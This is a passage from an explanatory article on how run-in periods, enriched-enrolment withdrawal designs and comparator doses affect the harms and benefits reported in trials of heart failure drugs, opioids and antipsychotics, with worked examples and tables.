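3. Give each person who was randomised a weight of 1 divided by that probability. Someone with a 90% chance of completing counts as 1.11 people, and someone with a 50% chance counts as 2.
4. Compare the treatments again using the weights.

Suppose 100 robust and 100 frail people enter a run-in, and 90 of the robust and 50 of the frail complete it and are randomised. After weighting, each group counts as 100 people, so the trial has the same mix of robust and frail patients as the group that entered the run-in.

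In PARADIGM-HF, the people most likely to leave before randomisation had low blood pressure, poor kidney function or more advanced heart failure. Desai and colleagues estimated that their absence had not changed the size of the benefit, according to a summary by the medical education site ReachMD. The analysis gave more weight to people with these characteristics who stayed in the trial, which should have reduced the benefit if the drug worked much less well in people with low blood pressure or poor kidney function.

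Researchers reached a similar answer for PARAGON-HF, a trial of the same drug in people whose hearts pump out a near-normal share of their blood but fill poorly. It also had successive run-ins, on valsartan and then on the combination, and 924 of the 5,746 people who entered (16%) did not complete them. The people who left were again sicker, so weighting raised the rate of hospital admissions and cardiovascular deaths. The rate ratio hardly changed, from 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) before weighting to 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) after. When events are more common, the same ratio means the drug prevents more of them, so the original result may slightly understate the absolute benefit for everyone who entered.

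The weighting works only if the people who left would have fared like the people with similar characteristics who stayed. This assumption is reasonable, though not certain, for deaths and hospital admissions. It is much weaker for side effects, since many people left because they reacted worse to the drug than others like them.

The earlier example shows how large the error can be. Suppose, using invented rates, that the drug causes hypotension in 4% of the robust people who complete the run-in, 10% of the frail people who complete it, and 60% of those who leave.

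| Group | Entered | Completed | Weight | Hypotension in those who completed | Hypotension in those who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 100 | 90 | 1.11 | 4% | 60% |
| Frail | 100 | 50 | 2 | 10% | 60% |

Among the 140 people randomised, the drug would cause hypotension in 6.1%. Weighting raises that to 7% because it restores the right number of frail people. But the true rate among all 200 who entered is 22%. Weighting underestimates it because it replaces each frail person who fainted with a frail person who did not.

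Patients' characteristics predict intolerance poorly, so better data on them would help little. Many people with low blood pressure or weak kidneys completed the PARADIGM-HF run-ins without trouble, which suggests, according to the ReachMD summary, that intolerance is hard to predict. The weighted analyses are therefore good evidence that the run-ins did not create the drug's benefit, but evidence about harm has to come from the run-in itself or from people who started the drug without first passing a test of tolerance.

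### Advanced heart failure and ordinary practice

The LIFE trial tested sacubitril–valsartan in patients of a kind PARADIGM-HF had hardly included. Bozkurt and colleagues describe participants who had symptoms even at rest or depended on drugs to strengthen the heartbeat. All took sacubitril–valsartan in a short run-in before the investigators assigned them to continue it or to take valsartan alone.

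The run-in used the lowest possible starting dose, yet 18% of patients could not tolerate it, mostly because of hypotension, according to ReachMD. In PARADIGM-HF, which used a much higher dose, only about 10% of patients left during the sacubitril–valsartan stage for any reason.

*Ten years real-world experience with sacubitril/valsartan in patients with heart failure* (Savarese, Basile and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% of the patients who passed the run-in and were assigned to continue the drug later stopped, compared with 21% of those on valsartan, a difference that could be due to chance. If 18% of people fail a run-in and 29% of the rest stop later, about 42% of those who start the drug do not stay on it. Some would have stopped for reasons other than side effects, but a reader who saw only the 29% would overestimate how many such patients can take the drug.

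The LIFE comparison did reveal one harm, high blood potassium, which occurred in 17% of people on sacubitril–valsartan and 9% on valsartan, although everyone had tolerated the combination at the start. A run-in of a few days can identify people who faint soon after starting the drug, but not those whose potassium rises slowly. The drug also did not clearly improve NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart and the trial's main outcome, so these patients had less to gain for the risk.

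PIONEER-HF is the nearest equivalent to COPERNICUS for sacubitril–valsartan. Its investigators assigned people in hospital with heart failure to that drug or enalapril without first testing whether they could tolerate either. Savarese and colleagues report that rates of symptomatic hypotension, kidney problems and high potassium were similar in the two groups. This is reassuring about starting sacubitril–valsartan instead of enalapril, but enalapril also lowers blood pressure, so similar rates do not mean that frail patients tolerate either drug well.

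Savarese and colleagues reviewed 45 papers, published up to March 2024, on the drug's use in ordinary practice. One of the nine reviewers works for Novartis, which makes the drug. The highest rate of hypotension they found was 17.6%, in a study that followed 794 patients for a year. The rate in PARADIGM-HF was 14.0% over about 27 months, so patients outside the trial may have had hypotension considerably more often in a given period. But the one-year study had no control group, and its staff may have looked for low blood pressure more carefully or defined it more loosely than the trial's staff did.

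By contrast, a comparison with enalapril in US insurance claims gives no sign that PARADIGM-HF understated the relative increase in hypotension on sacubitril–valsartan. The claims showed 3.4 episodes per 100 person-years on sacubitril–valsartan and 2.5 on enalapril, an increase of 35%, compared with about 50% in PARADIGM-HF. The absolute rates in the claims are low partly because a doctor who notes that a patient felt dizzy may never bill for it.

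Dose complicates both comparisons. To enter the randomised part of PARADIGM-HF, people had to tolerate the full target dose. Lais notes that this may be more than patients commonly reach in routine care, and Savarese and colleagues found that only 15% to 25% reach it. In a German database of about 12,000 patients, two thirds started on the lowest dose. Doctors outside the trial were treating less carefully selected patients with less of the drug. Looser selection would raise the rate of side effects and lower doses would reduce it, so similar rates in the trial and in practice don't prove that the run-ins had no effect.

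Many patients also stop taking the drug. In an analysis of 29,546 users in the US, the UK and Sweden who had been in hospital with heart failure, 27% stopped within a year. In the German data, 71% were still taking it after 12 months. These databases rarely show why people stop, and cost or a doctor's caution may matter as much as side effects. Savarese and colleagues conclude that experience in practice mirrors the trials. That is fair as a comparison with older drugs, but the databases are a better guide to whether a patient will still be taking the tablets in a year, because the trial participants had already tolerated them for a month.

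### What 177 trials can and cannot rule out

Each of these trials tested one drug in one kind of patient. *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*, by Murphy and colleagues, examines whether run-ins matter on average. It compares 66 trials with a run-in to 111 without. Together, these 177 trials had 668,901 participants and tested drugs that lower blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar to prevent heart disease and strokes.

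Murphy and colleagues matched each run-in trial to trials without a run-in that tested the same class of drug in similar patients, with a similar control group and outcome. They divided the relative risk in the run-in trial by the relative risk in its matches. A ratio of 1 means that the relative risks were the same. A ratio below 1 means that the drug looked more effective after a run-in, or safer if the outcome was a side effect.

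| Outcome | Relative risk with a run-in | Relative risk without | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 (0.90 to 1.01) |
| Death from any cause | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 (0.91 to 1.03) |
| Stopping the drug because of adverse events | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) |

None of the ratios differs significantly from 1. (The paper's abstract gives the last upper limit as 1.21, but its results table gives 1.29, which fits the other figures.) Murphy and colleagues conclude that any effect on benefit is too small to change medical guidelines, and that run-ins are unlikely to bias estimates of relative harm.

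The conclusion about benefit is fairly well supported. At the lower limit of 0.90, a run-in could make a true 12% reduction in cardiovascular events look like 21%. That difference would matter to some patients, but the best estimate is much smaller.

The conclusion about harm is stronger than the data support. Without a run-in, people on these drugs were 19% more likely than the control group to stop because of an adverse event. Multiplying that relative risk of 1.19 by the interval's lower limit of 0.85 gives 1.01. The data are therefore compatible with a typical run-in hiding nearly all the extra withdrawals a drug causes, but also with a run-in making the drug look much harder to tolerate. When Murphy and colleagues adjusted for age, length of follow-up and other differences between the trials, the ratio fell to 0.86 (0.68 to 1.07). That would mean run-ins lower recorded harm, but this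 result was not significant either.

An average over these trials is also a weak test of the concern that carvedilol raises. In 42 of the 66 trials, participants took only a placebo before randomisation, and only 23 trials had a run-in that included an active treatment. If active run-ins cut the relative risk of stopping by 20% and placebo run-ins left it unchanged, the average cut would be about 7%, well within the confidence interval. Most people also tolerate the drugs in these trials well from the first day, which is not true of beta-blockers in heart failure.

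Run-ins may remove people who would stop treatment whatever they were taking. In trials with run-ins, 12.8 per 1,000 people in the control groups stopped each year because of adverse events, compared with 34.9 in trials without. Most of these people were on placebo or usual care, so the study drug can't be the reason. The difference was not statistically significant, because the rates varied so much between trials. But if it is real, run-ins lower the rate of withdrawals in the drug group even when the relative risk is correct.

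Murphy and colleagues did not compare adverse events of all kinds, because the trials reported them too inconsistently. Only 20 of the 66 trials clearly stated how many people had left the run-in because of an adverse event. For the other 46, nobody outside the trial can make even the rough calculation that was possible for carvedilol.

### Packer's defence of run-ins

Packer helped to run the US carvedilol trial, COPERNICUS and PARADIGM-HF, so he has worked on trials with and without run-ins. In the NEJM debate, he argued that run-ins followed by randomisation make a trial more realistic because they imitate how doctors prescribe a drug and continue it only if the patient tolerates it. He added that the FDA had strongly supported the double run-in in PARADIGM-HF.

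John McMurray, who also led the trial, gave a more specific reason for the enalapril stage. Regulators needed to know that the control group was taking a dose of enalapril already proven to save lives. If many of those patients had cut their dose because of side effects, sacubitril–valsartan might have done better only because the control group was taking too little enalapril.

Kidney trouble and high potassium were less common on sacubitril–valsartan than on enalapril. Prasad suspected that the run-ins had reduced some of these side effects. Packer doubted that a few weeks of screening for tolerance to both drugs could explain the results, and questioned disregarding 27 months of data because of it. This reply is strong for harms that build up slowly, but weaker for carvedilol, whose harms come mostly at the start.

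Prasad's main objection was that such a trial doesn't answer the question doctors usually face, which is whether to start a new patient on drug A or drug B. To answer that, he would randomise people to start one or the other, let them switch if they could not tolerate it, and analyse everyone in the group they were first assigned to. PARADIGM-HF tested whether people who had already taken and tolerated both drugs did better by staying on the new one or going back to the old one. That is the right question for a patient who is doing well after a month on sacubitril–valsartan, but not for one who has taken neither drug.

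Doctors do try a drug before committing a patient to it, as Packer says, but some patients may be harmed before they stop taking it, as with spironolactone in ACHIEVE. If a run-in imitates the first month of ordinary treatment, any harm during it is part of the harm of prescribing the drug, and investigators should report it with the other safety results.

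## Opioid trials that randomised only patients who did well on the drug

The heart failure run-ins removed people who could not tolerate the drug. Many trials of opioid painkillers also remove people whose pain does not improve. Investigators give everyone the opioid, keep the patients who do well on it, and then randomly assign some of them to stop. This design is called enriched enrolment randomised withdrawal (EERW).

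Opioids such as morphine and oxycodone commonly cause nausea, drowsiness and constipation, and can cause addiction and fatal overdose. EERW trials tend to undercount nausea and drowsiness because they randomise only patients who did well on the drug. They have also revealed little about addiction and overdose, but mainly because they were short, and conventional trials of the same length also reveal little about these harms.

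### How the design works

A typical EERW trial of an opioid has four steps:

1. Everyone starts on a low dose, and staff raise it over several weeks until the pain is under control or the side effects become too troublesome. This stage is open-label, meaning that patients and staff know what the patients are taking.
2. The investigators drop people who cannot tolerate the drug or whose pain has not fallen enough.
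3. They randomly assign the rest to stay on the opioid or switch to placebo. Staff taper the placebo group's dose in disguised steps to limit withdrawal symptoms.
4. They compare how many people in each group lose their pain relief over the following weeks, often 12.

*Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials* (Lehert, 2026) traces the design to 1975. It was originally attractive because it limited patients' time on placebo. The FDA's guidance on enrichment similarly states that when long-term placebo treatment would be unethical or impractical, randomised withdrawal can test whether a drug keeps working. Psychiatrists and epilepsy specialists use it to find out whether patients relapse when they stop a drug.

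An early trial with this design, published in 1992, tested tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Of the 632 patients who entered, the investigators randomised only the 215 who had improved on the drug. Over the next six weeks, patients given tacrine declined less than those given placebo. Tacrine can damage the liver, usually in the first three months, so some of the people it harmed would have left before the final comparison.

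### Three effects on the count of side effects

Suppose 30% of people feel sick in their first weeks on an opioid, compared with 10% on placebo. A conventional trial, which randomises people before the first dose, would record a difference of 20 percentage points. An EERW trial of the same drug would record a much smaller one.

Some people who react badly to the opioid drop out before randomisation. If 100 people start the drug, 30 feel sick and 15 of those 30 drop out, then 15 of the 85 who are randomised (18%) still feel sick. Nausea and drowsiness also often fade after a few weeks as people get used to the drug. If five of those 15 have recovered by the time the comparison starts, the rate falls to 12%.

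Third, withdrawal can add to the harms recorded in the placebo group. People who stop an opioid after weeks of use can have symptoms including nausea, vomiting and anxiety. If the taper causes nausea in another 5% of the placebo group, the drug appears to prevent nausea.

| Invented example | Nausea on the opioid | Nausea on placebo | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional trial | 30% | 10% | +20 |
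| People who react badly have left | 18% | 10% | +8 |
| Some of the others have adapted | 12% | 10% | +2 |
| The placebo group has withdrawal symptoms | 12% | 15% | −3 |

Withdrawal symptoms are caused by the opioid, but they are recorded as harms in the placebo group. A slow taper should reduce them, though not every trial has used one. Moore, Wiffen and colleagues (2015) examined 25 EERW trials in *Systematic review of enriched enrolment, randomised withdrawal trial designs in chronic pain* and listed inadequate tapering among the risks of bias.

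Patients may also guess from a change in their bowel habits that they are on placebo, the problem Laursen and colleagues raised about run-ins. As a partial remedy, the neurologist and epidemiologist John Farrar suggested in a talk to the FDA's advisers that the taper start at a random time over a few weeks, so that patients do not know when the switch happens (Farrar, 2023).

### Side effects in 62 opioid trials

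Furlan, Chaparro and colleagues (2011), in *A comparison between enriched and nonenriched enrollment randomized withdrawal trials of opioids*, tested whether the enriched enrolment randomised withdrawal (EERW) design changes the results. They compared EERW trials with the others in a set of 62 randomised trials of opioids for chronic non-cancer pain. They counted a side effect as clinically relevant if it was at least 10 percentage points more common on the opioid.

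The two designs gave similar results for pain (P = 0.6) and physical function (P = 0.3). The other trials showed clinically relevant differences in nausea, vomiting, sleepiness, dizziness and itching, but the EERW trials did not. Furlan and colleagues concluded that the EERW design does not appear to bias results on benefit but does underestimate side effects.

The finding on side effects is what we would expect if people who react badly leave early, and it covers five common symptoms, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 10-point cut-off is crude. It counts an 11-point difference as relevant but not a 9-point one, so a doctor cannot use the finding to work out how much nausea the EERW trials missed.

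The finding on benefit is weaker, because Lehert took only eight EERW trials from this review, and a comparison of so few trials can easily miss a real difference.

### Disagreement about the benefit

A larger comparison, which Farrar showed the FDA's advisers, also found only a small difference between the two designs. In 49 conventional trials published since 2007, opioids lowered pain by 0.66 points more than placebo on a scale of 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.81). In 21 EERW trials, the difference from placebo was 0.81 points (0.64 to 0.99).

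*Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia* (Froentjes, Barrington and colleagues, July 2026), a review of opioids for arthritis and chronic low back pain, found a much larger gap. It counted how many people's pain fell by about 30% or more, and treated anyone who dropped out as a failure. In conventional trials lasting up to four weeks, people on opioids were 42% more likely than the control group to get that much relief. In nine conventional trials lasting at least 12 weeks, they were no more likely to (relative risk 0.91, 0.73 to 1.14). In nine EERW trials of similar length, they were 29% more likely (1.29, 1.22 to 1.37).

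Froentjes and colleagues suspect that withdrawal exaggerated the benefit in the EERW trials. Weeks on an opioid may make people more sensitive to pain, an effect called opioid-induced hyperalgesia, so patients switched to placebo may have felt more pain than if they had never taken the drug.

That may be true, but selection alone could explain the gap. Suppose 62% of the people who start an opioid reach randomisation, the average in the EERW trials Lehert studied. Suppose also that the other 38% would have had the same chance of relief on placebo as everyone else. If they did as well on the opioid as on placebo, the relative risk for everyone who started it would be 0.62 × 1.29 + 0.38, or 1.18. If they all stopped the opioid and counted as failures, it would be 0.62 × 1.29, or 0.80. The conventional trials' result of 0.91 lies between the two.

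On this reading, both results can be right, because the 0.91 applies to patients deciding whether to start an opioid and the 1.29 to patients who have done well on one for several weeks and are deciding whether to stop.

Lehert's analysis, published in September 2026, covered 36 EERW trials, 22 of them in pain. He measured how much patients improved in the open-label stage and what share of them the investigators then randomised. Neither measure was significantly related to the size of the drug's effect, and he concluded that the design does not seem to bias the estimate.

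This is weak reassurance about benefit, and none about harm because Lehert did not measure side effects. All 36 trials used the EERW design, so his analysis could not detect a bias they all shared. His estimate of the effect of selection was also imprecise. The drugs' average effect was about 2 on his standardised scale, and the confidence interval for selection is wide enough that a typical difference between trials in the share of patients randomised could shift that effect by about 1.

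Lehert agrees with Froentjes and colleagues that researchers should not simply average enriched enrolment randomised withdrawal (EERW) trials with conventional ones. Two earlier reviews that favoured opioids had included both kinds. Lehert would combine them only in an analysis that also estimates the effect of the design. Froentjes and colleagues would leave EERW trials out when the question is whether to start an opioid. They excluded these trials from their own analysis. This was not in their original plan because they had not known of the design, but they made the decision before analysing any data.

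They also found that the design is common in opioid research and rare for milder painkillers. Ten of 37 otherwise eligible opioid trials used it, but none of the 49 trials of paracetamol or anti-inflammatory gels they checked did. The design would suit a company that wanted its opioid to look good, but there is also less need to find out who can tolerate paracetamol, because it causes few early side effects.

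### A long-term trial required since 2013

Opioid trials have usually compared the drug with placebo for no more than 12 weeks, though some patients take opioids for years. In September 2013, after doctors and others raised concerns about addiction and overdose, the FDA ordered the makers of long-acting opioids to run a trial lasting at least a year. At first the trial was mainly meant to measure opioid-induced hyperalgesia, an increased sensitivity to pain caused by the drugs. The agency later put more emphasis on whether the drugs keep working.

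In their first attempt, the companies planned to randomise 820 people who were already taking opioids, according to slides published by the FDA, but had randomised only 32 when they stopped the trial after 16 months. Potential participants feared withdrawal and losing access to their medicine. Between 2018 and 2020 the companies proposed three other designs, and the FDA had objections to each. In one, the placebo group could have taken so much short-acting opioid for breakthrough pain that the trial would have compared one opioid with another.

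By 2021 the FDA had come to favour an EERW trial, for reasons it set out in a briefing for an advisory committee (FDA, 2023). Under the draft protocol, patients would take long-acting morphine for 42 weeks before randomisation, with about six weeks of titration followed by 36 weeks of further treatment. The investigators would then assign 400 people to stay on morphine or taper to placebo over one to eight weeks, and follow them for ten weeks in all.

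The agency worried mainly about dropout. In eight earlier trials of long-acting opioids, only 66% of people on the opioid and 62% of those on placebo had completed 12 weeks. In a year-long trial even more people would drop out, and if different kinds of people left each group, the groups would no longer be comparable.

The briefing described two alternatives that would randomise people near the start. One would compare a long-acting opioid with placebo for 52 weeks, but the FDA expected that people in severe pain would refuse to join or would soon leave. The other would compare opioids with non-opioid treatment for a year. The agency feared that this design would attract people with milder pain, since those who need opioids have usually already tried the other treatments.

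An EERW trial moves most dropout to before randomisation, where it cannot unbalance the groups. The companies expected to start 1,100 people on morphine to randomise 400, so nearly two thirds would leave before randomisation. The FDA accepted that such a trial would not reliably show what share of patients respond to and tolerate the drug, or how well it works in everyone prescribed it. It could show whether some patients still benefit after most of a year.

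This is a reasonable argument for using the design to study benefit, but it does not help much with hyperalgesia, the harm the FDA originally wanted to measure. Everyone would be taking morphine during the 42 weeks when hyperalgesia might develop, and according to the briefing there would be no effective comparison group. A patient whose pain got worse might have hyperalgesia, a worsening back or growing tolerance to the drug.

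### Addiction and overdose in long-term users

The FDA had also ordered observational studies of addiction and overdose, and these produced results first. In one, researchers interviewed two groups of patients (978 and 1,244) who had recently begun long-term opioid treatment. In the other, they searched the records of 220,249 such patients for overdoses. The FDA (2025) published the main findings in July.

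| Outcome | Period | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse (taking the drug for pain, but not as directed) | 12 months | about 22% |
| Abuse (taking it for its psychological or physical effects) | 12 months | about 9% |
| Moderate or severe addiction | 12 months | 1% to 6% |
| First overdose, fatal or not | 5 years | 1.5% to 4% |

The range for addiction depends partly on the definition the researchers used. The standard criteria gave 3% to 6%. A stricter version, which mostly ignored symptoms that patients explained by their pain, gave 1% to 2%. About 17% of the first overdoses were fatal.

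Neither study had a comparison group of similar patients who were not taking opioids, so the figures do not show how many of these events the prescriptions caused. Some of the overdoses may have involved heroin or illicit fentanyl, and some may have happened after the patient stopped taking the prescribed drug.

Other weaknesses could have made the figures too low. The addiction analysis counted only patients who completed an interview after 12 months, which someone with a serious drug problem may be less likely to do. The overdose study excluded anyone with a recorded overdose in the previous nine months. It also lost track of about 80% of its patients within five years, which could have biased the result in either direction.

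The FDA required manufacturers to add these estimates to the prescribing information for opioid painkillers. It also told them to remove the phrase "extended treatment period", which could suggest that evidence supported using the drugs indefinitely. The new wording stresses that higher doses carry greater risks and that the risks persist throughout treatment.

In July 2025, almost 12 years after the original order, the long-term trial was still to come. In its announcement that month, the FDA acknowledged that there were no adequate controlled studies of long-term effectiveness, and promised to monitor the trial closely so that it would finish on time. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many of the studies the FDA orders after approving a product are late.

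### Selection or short trials

Of the 62 trials Furlan and colleagues reviewed, 61 lasted less than 16 weeks. Conventional trials of that length still detected the extra nausea and dizziness, so short duration cannot explain why the EERW trials missed them. The people most affected had probably left or adapted before randomisation, so a longer randomised stage would not solve the problem.

Overdoses, by contrast, are rare enough that most small trials would record none, whether or not they used the EERW design. If 1.5% to 4% of long-term users overdose within five years, at a steady rate, 200 people on an opioid for 12 weeks would have an average of 0.1 to 0.4 overdoses among them. Measuring a harm this rare takes very large numbers of patients and years of follow-up, which is why the FDA turned to insurance and health records.

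Both problems affect how much addiction a trial finds. Addiction can take months to develop, so a 12-week trial will miss many cases, and the people most at risk may never enter. The most consistent risk factor in the observational studies was a history of problems with alcohol or other drugs, and in the interview study about three in ten patients had such a history from before the past year. The draft protocol for the year-long trial excludes people with a diagnosed substance use disorder, other than nicotine or caffeine disorders. This protects them, but it also means the trial would probably find less addiction than occurs among ordinary long-term users.

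The long open-label stage could still provide useful figures on addiction, even without a control group, because addiction to a painkiller is rare among people who have never taken it. Investigators could count new addictions among the 666 patients due to start the 36-week stage. They would have to include everyone who left before randomisation, since some may have left because of misuse or loss of control over the drug.

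### The defence that the design mirrors practice

Farrar defends EERW trials much as Packer defended the heart failure run-ins, arguing that doctors also continue a drug only in patients who do well on it. Farrar accepts that the randomised stage does not show what happens to everyone who starts the drug, but points out that the titration stage records side effects in all of them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best support for this defence. In the 1980s doctors gave rhythm drugs to people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack, believing that suppressing the extra beats would prevent sudden death. They continued a drug if the heart tracing improved. The CAST investigators copied this practice by first giving all the patients a rhythm drug, then randomising only those whose extra beats it suppressed, about three quarters of them.

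Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 people (8.3%) taking one of them died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) taking placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Doctors who watched only the heart tracings would have thought the patients on these drugs were doing well.

CAST shows that a trial that selects responders can reveal a serious harm, but it was well suited to finding this one. Its main outcome was death, which patients cannot misreport, and the drugs went on killing people for months after the selection stage. Patients who passed that stage were not protected, because suppressing their extra heartbeats did not prevent the fatal rhythm disturbances.

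Unlike the harm in CAST, nausea from opioids comes mostly at the start of treatment, and the people who get through titration are by definition those who could tolerate it. Opioid withdrawal also makes the placebo group feel worse, whereas in CAST the people who stopped the drug were safer.

CAST-II, the second stage of the same research programme, tested a third drug, moricizine, but this time the investigators randomised people before the first dose. Within two weeks, 17 of 665 people on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. In the longer comparison that followed, 49 people on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of a disturbed heart rhythm, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the investigators had used a selection stage, giving everyone moricizine for two weeks before starting the comparison,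 they would have missed most of the evidence that it was dangerous.

Farrar's point about the titration stage doesn't solve this problem. If everyone in CAST-II had taken moricizine from the start, the investigators would have seen about 34 deaths and cardiac arrests among 1,325 people who had recently had heart attacks. Without a control group, they might have attributed these events to the patients' heart disease. Opioid investigators have the same difficulty telling whether the drug caused common symptoms such as nausea and dizziness.

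Investigators can measure early harm by randomising twice. They first assign people to start the drug or a placebo, and then randomise those who do well on the drug to continue or stop. Lehert lists a version of this among the alternatives to the standard enriched enrolment randomised withdrawal (EERW) design. It needs more patients, and some of them must begin on placebo, which EERW was meant to avoid. For an opioid, though, the first stage need last only a few weeks to measure most of the nausea, dizziness and drowsiness that the standard design misses.

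## Antipsychotics and painkillers: the choice of dose and comparator

The opioid trials missed side effects because the investigators randomised only patients who did well on the drug. A trial that enrols the right patients and keeps them all can still mislead doctors about harm if it compares a new drug with too high a dose of an old one, or tests the new drug at too low a dose.

Trials of newer drugs for schizophrenia often used high doses of haloperidol, an older drug, as the comparator. In PRECISION, a trial of painkillers for arthritis, most patients could take only a modest dose of celecoxib, the drug whose safety was in doubt, while investigators could raise the doses of its two comparators. Both choices of dose favour the newer drug, but the doses in PRECISION are much easier to defend.

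### Why the dose of haloperidol matters

Schizophrenia can cause hallucinations and delusions, called positive symptoms, and a loss of emotion, speech and motivation, called negative symptoms. Older antipsychotics block receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that also helps control movement, so they can cause stiffness, tremor and restlessness, known as extrapyramidal side effects. Newer "atypical" antipsychotics, such as risperidone and olanzapine, were expected to work better and cause fewer of these effects.

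Beyond a certain point, raising the dose of haloperidol causes more movement side effects and brings little extra benefit. Hugenholtz, Heerdink and colleagues (2006), in *Haloperidol Dose When Used as Active Comparator in Randomized Controlled Trials*, report that the benefit starts to level off at about 3.3 mg a day. *Positive and Negative Symptoms Changes in Schizophrenia Patients on Antipsychotic Treatment*, a 2026 analysis, puts the best dose higher. In dose-finding trials, it was about 7.5 mg for positive symptoms and 6 mg for negative ones, and larger doses were less effective.

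Side effects may explain part of that decline. Haloperidol can make patients stiff, slow and expressionless, which looks much like negative symptoms. Too high a dose of haloperidol in the comparison group can therefore make a newer drug look more effective as well as safer.

### The 12 mg threshold

Geddes, Freemantle and colleagues looked for this effect in a December 2000 review in the *British Medical Journal*. They pooled 52 randomised trials, with 12,649 patients, that tested six atypical drugs, mostly against the older drugs haloperidol or chlorpromazine. They compared symptom scores, side effects and dropout rates, which they used to measure overall tolerability.

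Results differed widely between trials, even trials of the same two drugs. To find out why, Geddes and colleagues used meta-regression, which treats each trial as one data point and tests whether the result changes with a given feature. The dose of the older drug explained the differences. Average haloperidol doses ranged from 6 to 22.5 mg a day, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *A Statistical Summary* (2001), and the newer drugs' advantage grew as the dose rose.

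In trials that used 12 mg of haloperidol a day or less, or an equivalent dose of another older drug, the atypical drugs caused fewer extrapyramidal side effects but were no better at relieving symptoms, and no fewer patients dropped out. Geddes and colleagues advised doctors to start with an older drug unless the patient had not responded to one before or had unacceptable movement side effects.

This result calls for caution because nobody assigned trials to high or low doses at random, so the high-dose trials may have differed in other ways. For instance, in Hugenholtz and colleagues' list of trials, every amisulpride trial with a known average dose used more than 12 mg of haloperidol, while both sertindole trials used 10 mg. Comparing high-dose trials with low-dose ones therefore partly compares different new drugs.

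The threshold for a low dose is also so high that a trial using 11 mg of haloperidol counted as low-dose, though 11 mg is well above the dose that now looks best. Some of the remaining difference in movement side effects may come from doses that were still too high. Half the trials followed patients for six and a half weeks or less, too short to show the harms that build up over years.

### How the doses compared with official advice

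Hugenholtz and colleagues checked whether the haloperidol doses in these trials were unusual. They found 51 trials of seven atypical drugs published before 2005, and 49 of them reported the average dose patients took. They compared those averages with the ranges recommended on the US label and in the British National Formulary, the UK's standard prescribing guide.

| Recommendation | Daily range | Trials with an average dose above the range |
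|---|---|---|
| US, moderate symptoms | 1–6 mg | More than 90% |
| UK, initial treatment | 3–9 mg | About 80% |
| US and UK, severe symptoms | 6–15 mg | About a third |

By the 12 mg threshold the trials look better. Going by the doses Hugenholtz and colleagues list, 21 of the 49 exceeded it.

Hugenholtz and colleagues argue that these trials enrolled few severely ill patients, because participants had to be well enough to give informed consent and the entry rules excluded people at risk of suicide. This weakens one possible defence of a high dose, that severely ill patients need it.

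A better defence is that many doctors prescribed similar doses of haloperidol. In *Which dose of haloperidol?*, Hilton, Taylor and Abel complain that doctors kept giving more than 20 mg a day despite good reasons not to. The American Psychiatric Association's guideline allowed 5 to 20 mg. An investigator who chose 15 mg may have copied colleagues. The average dose in the trials also fell from 18.8 mg in 1988–1994 to 11.5 mg in 2000–2004, which looks more like a change in medical habits than a lasting plan to make haloperidol look bad.

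How doctors should read the results depends on the dose a patient would otherwise have taken, not on the investigators' motives. If she would have taken 15 mg of haloperidol, a trial against that dose correctly predicts how many side effects she will avoid by taking the new drug, but if she would have taken 5 mg, the trial exaggerates the difference.

### CATIE and its milder comparator

Most trials of the new atypical drugs came from companies seeking approval and lasted four to eight weeks, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). NIMH funded a longer, more independent trial, the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE). *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005) reports on 1,493 patients followed for up to 18 months at 57 US sites. By then the atypical drugs had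 90% of the US market. The drug companies donated supplies and advised on the doses of their own products, but had no other part in the design or analysis.

CATIE's investigators chose perphenazine, an older drug with milder side effects, over haloperidol. They limited the dose to 8 to 32 mg a day because they thought movement side effects might have biased earlier comparisons. Patients took about 21 mg a day on average.

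The main outcome was whether patients stopped their assigned drug for any reason, and about three quarters of them did.

| Drug | Stopped for any reason | Stopped because of side effects | Stopped because of movement side effects | Gained more than 7% in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perphenazine | 75% | 15% | 8% | 12% |
| Olanzapine | 64% | 18% | 2% | 30% |
| Quetiapine | 82% | 15% | 3% | 16% |
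| Risperidone | 74% | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| Ziprasidone | 79% | 15% | 4% | 7% |

Patients stayed on olanzapine longest, but its advantage over perphenazine was not significant after Lieberman and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Perphenazine did no worse than the newer drugs on rating scales for stiffness, restlessness and involuntary movements, but more patients stopped taking it because of movement side effects. So the modest dose removed much, but not all, of the older drug's disadvantage.

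One exclusion protected patients but may also have made perphenazine look safer. Long use of antipsychotics can cause tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements that often affect the face. The investigators did not assign perphenazine to the 231 randomised patients who already had the condition. They compared perphenazine with the other drugs only among patients without it, which kept the comparison fair but left out the people already known to be prone to this harm.

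CATIE also had only a 76% chance of detecting a 12-percentage-point difference between perphenazine and a newer drug in the share of patients who stopped treatment, and it would often have missed a smaller difference. Its results therefore do not prove that perphenazine is as good as quetiapine or risperidone.

### A larger review of the haloperidol trials

Leucht, Corves and colleagues (2009), in *Second-generation versus first-generation antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia*, revisited the question by pooling 150 double-blind trials with 21,533 participants, nearly three times as many trials as Geddes and colleagues had. They excluded trials that were not fully blinded because those systematically favoured the newer drugs. Haloperidol was the comparator in 95 of the 150 trials.

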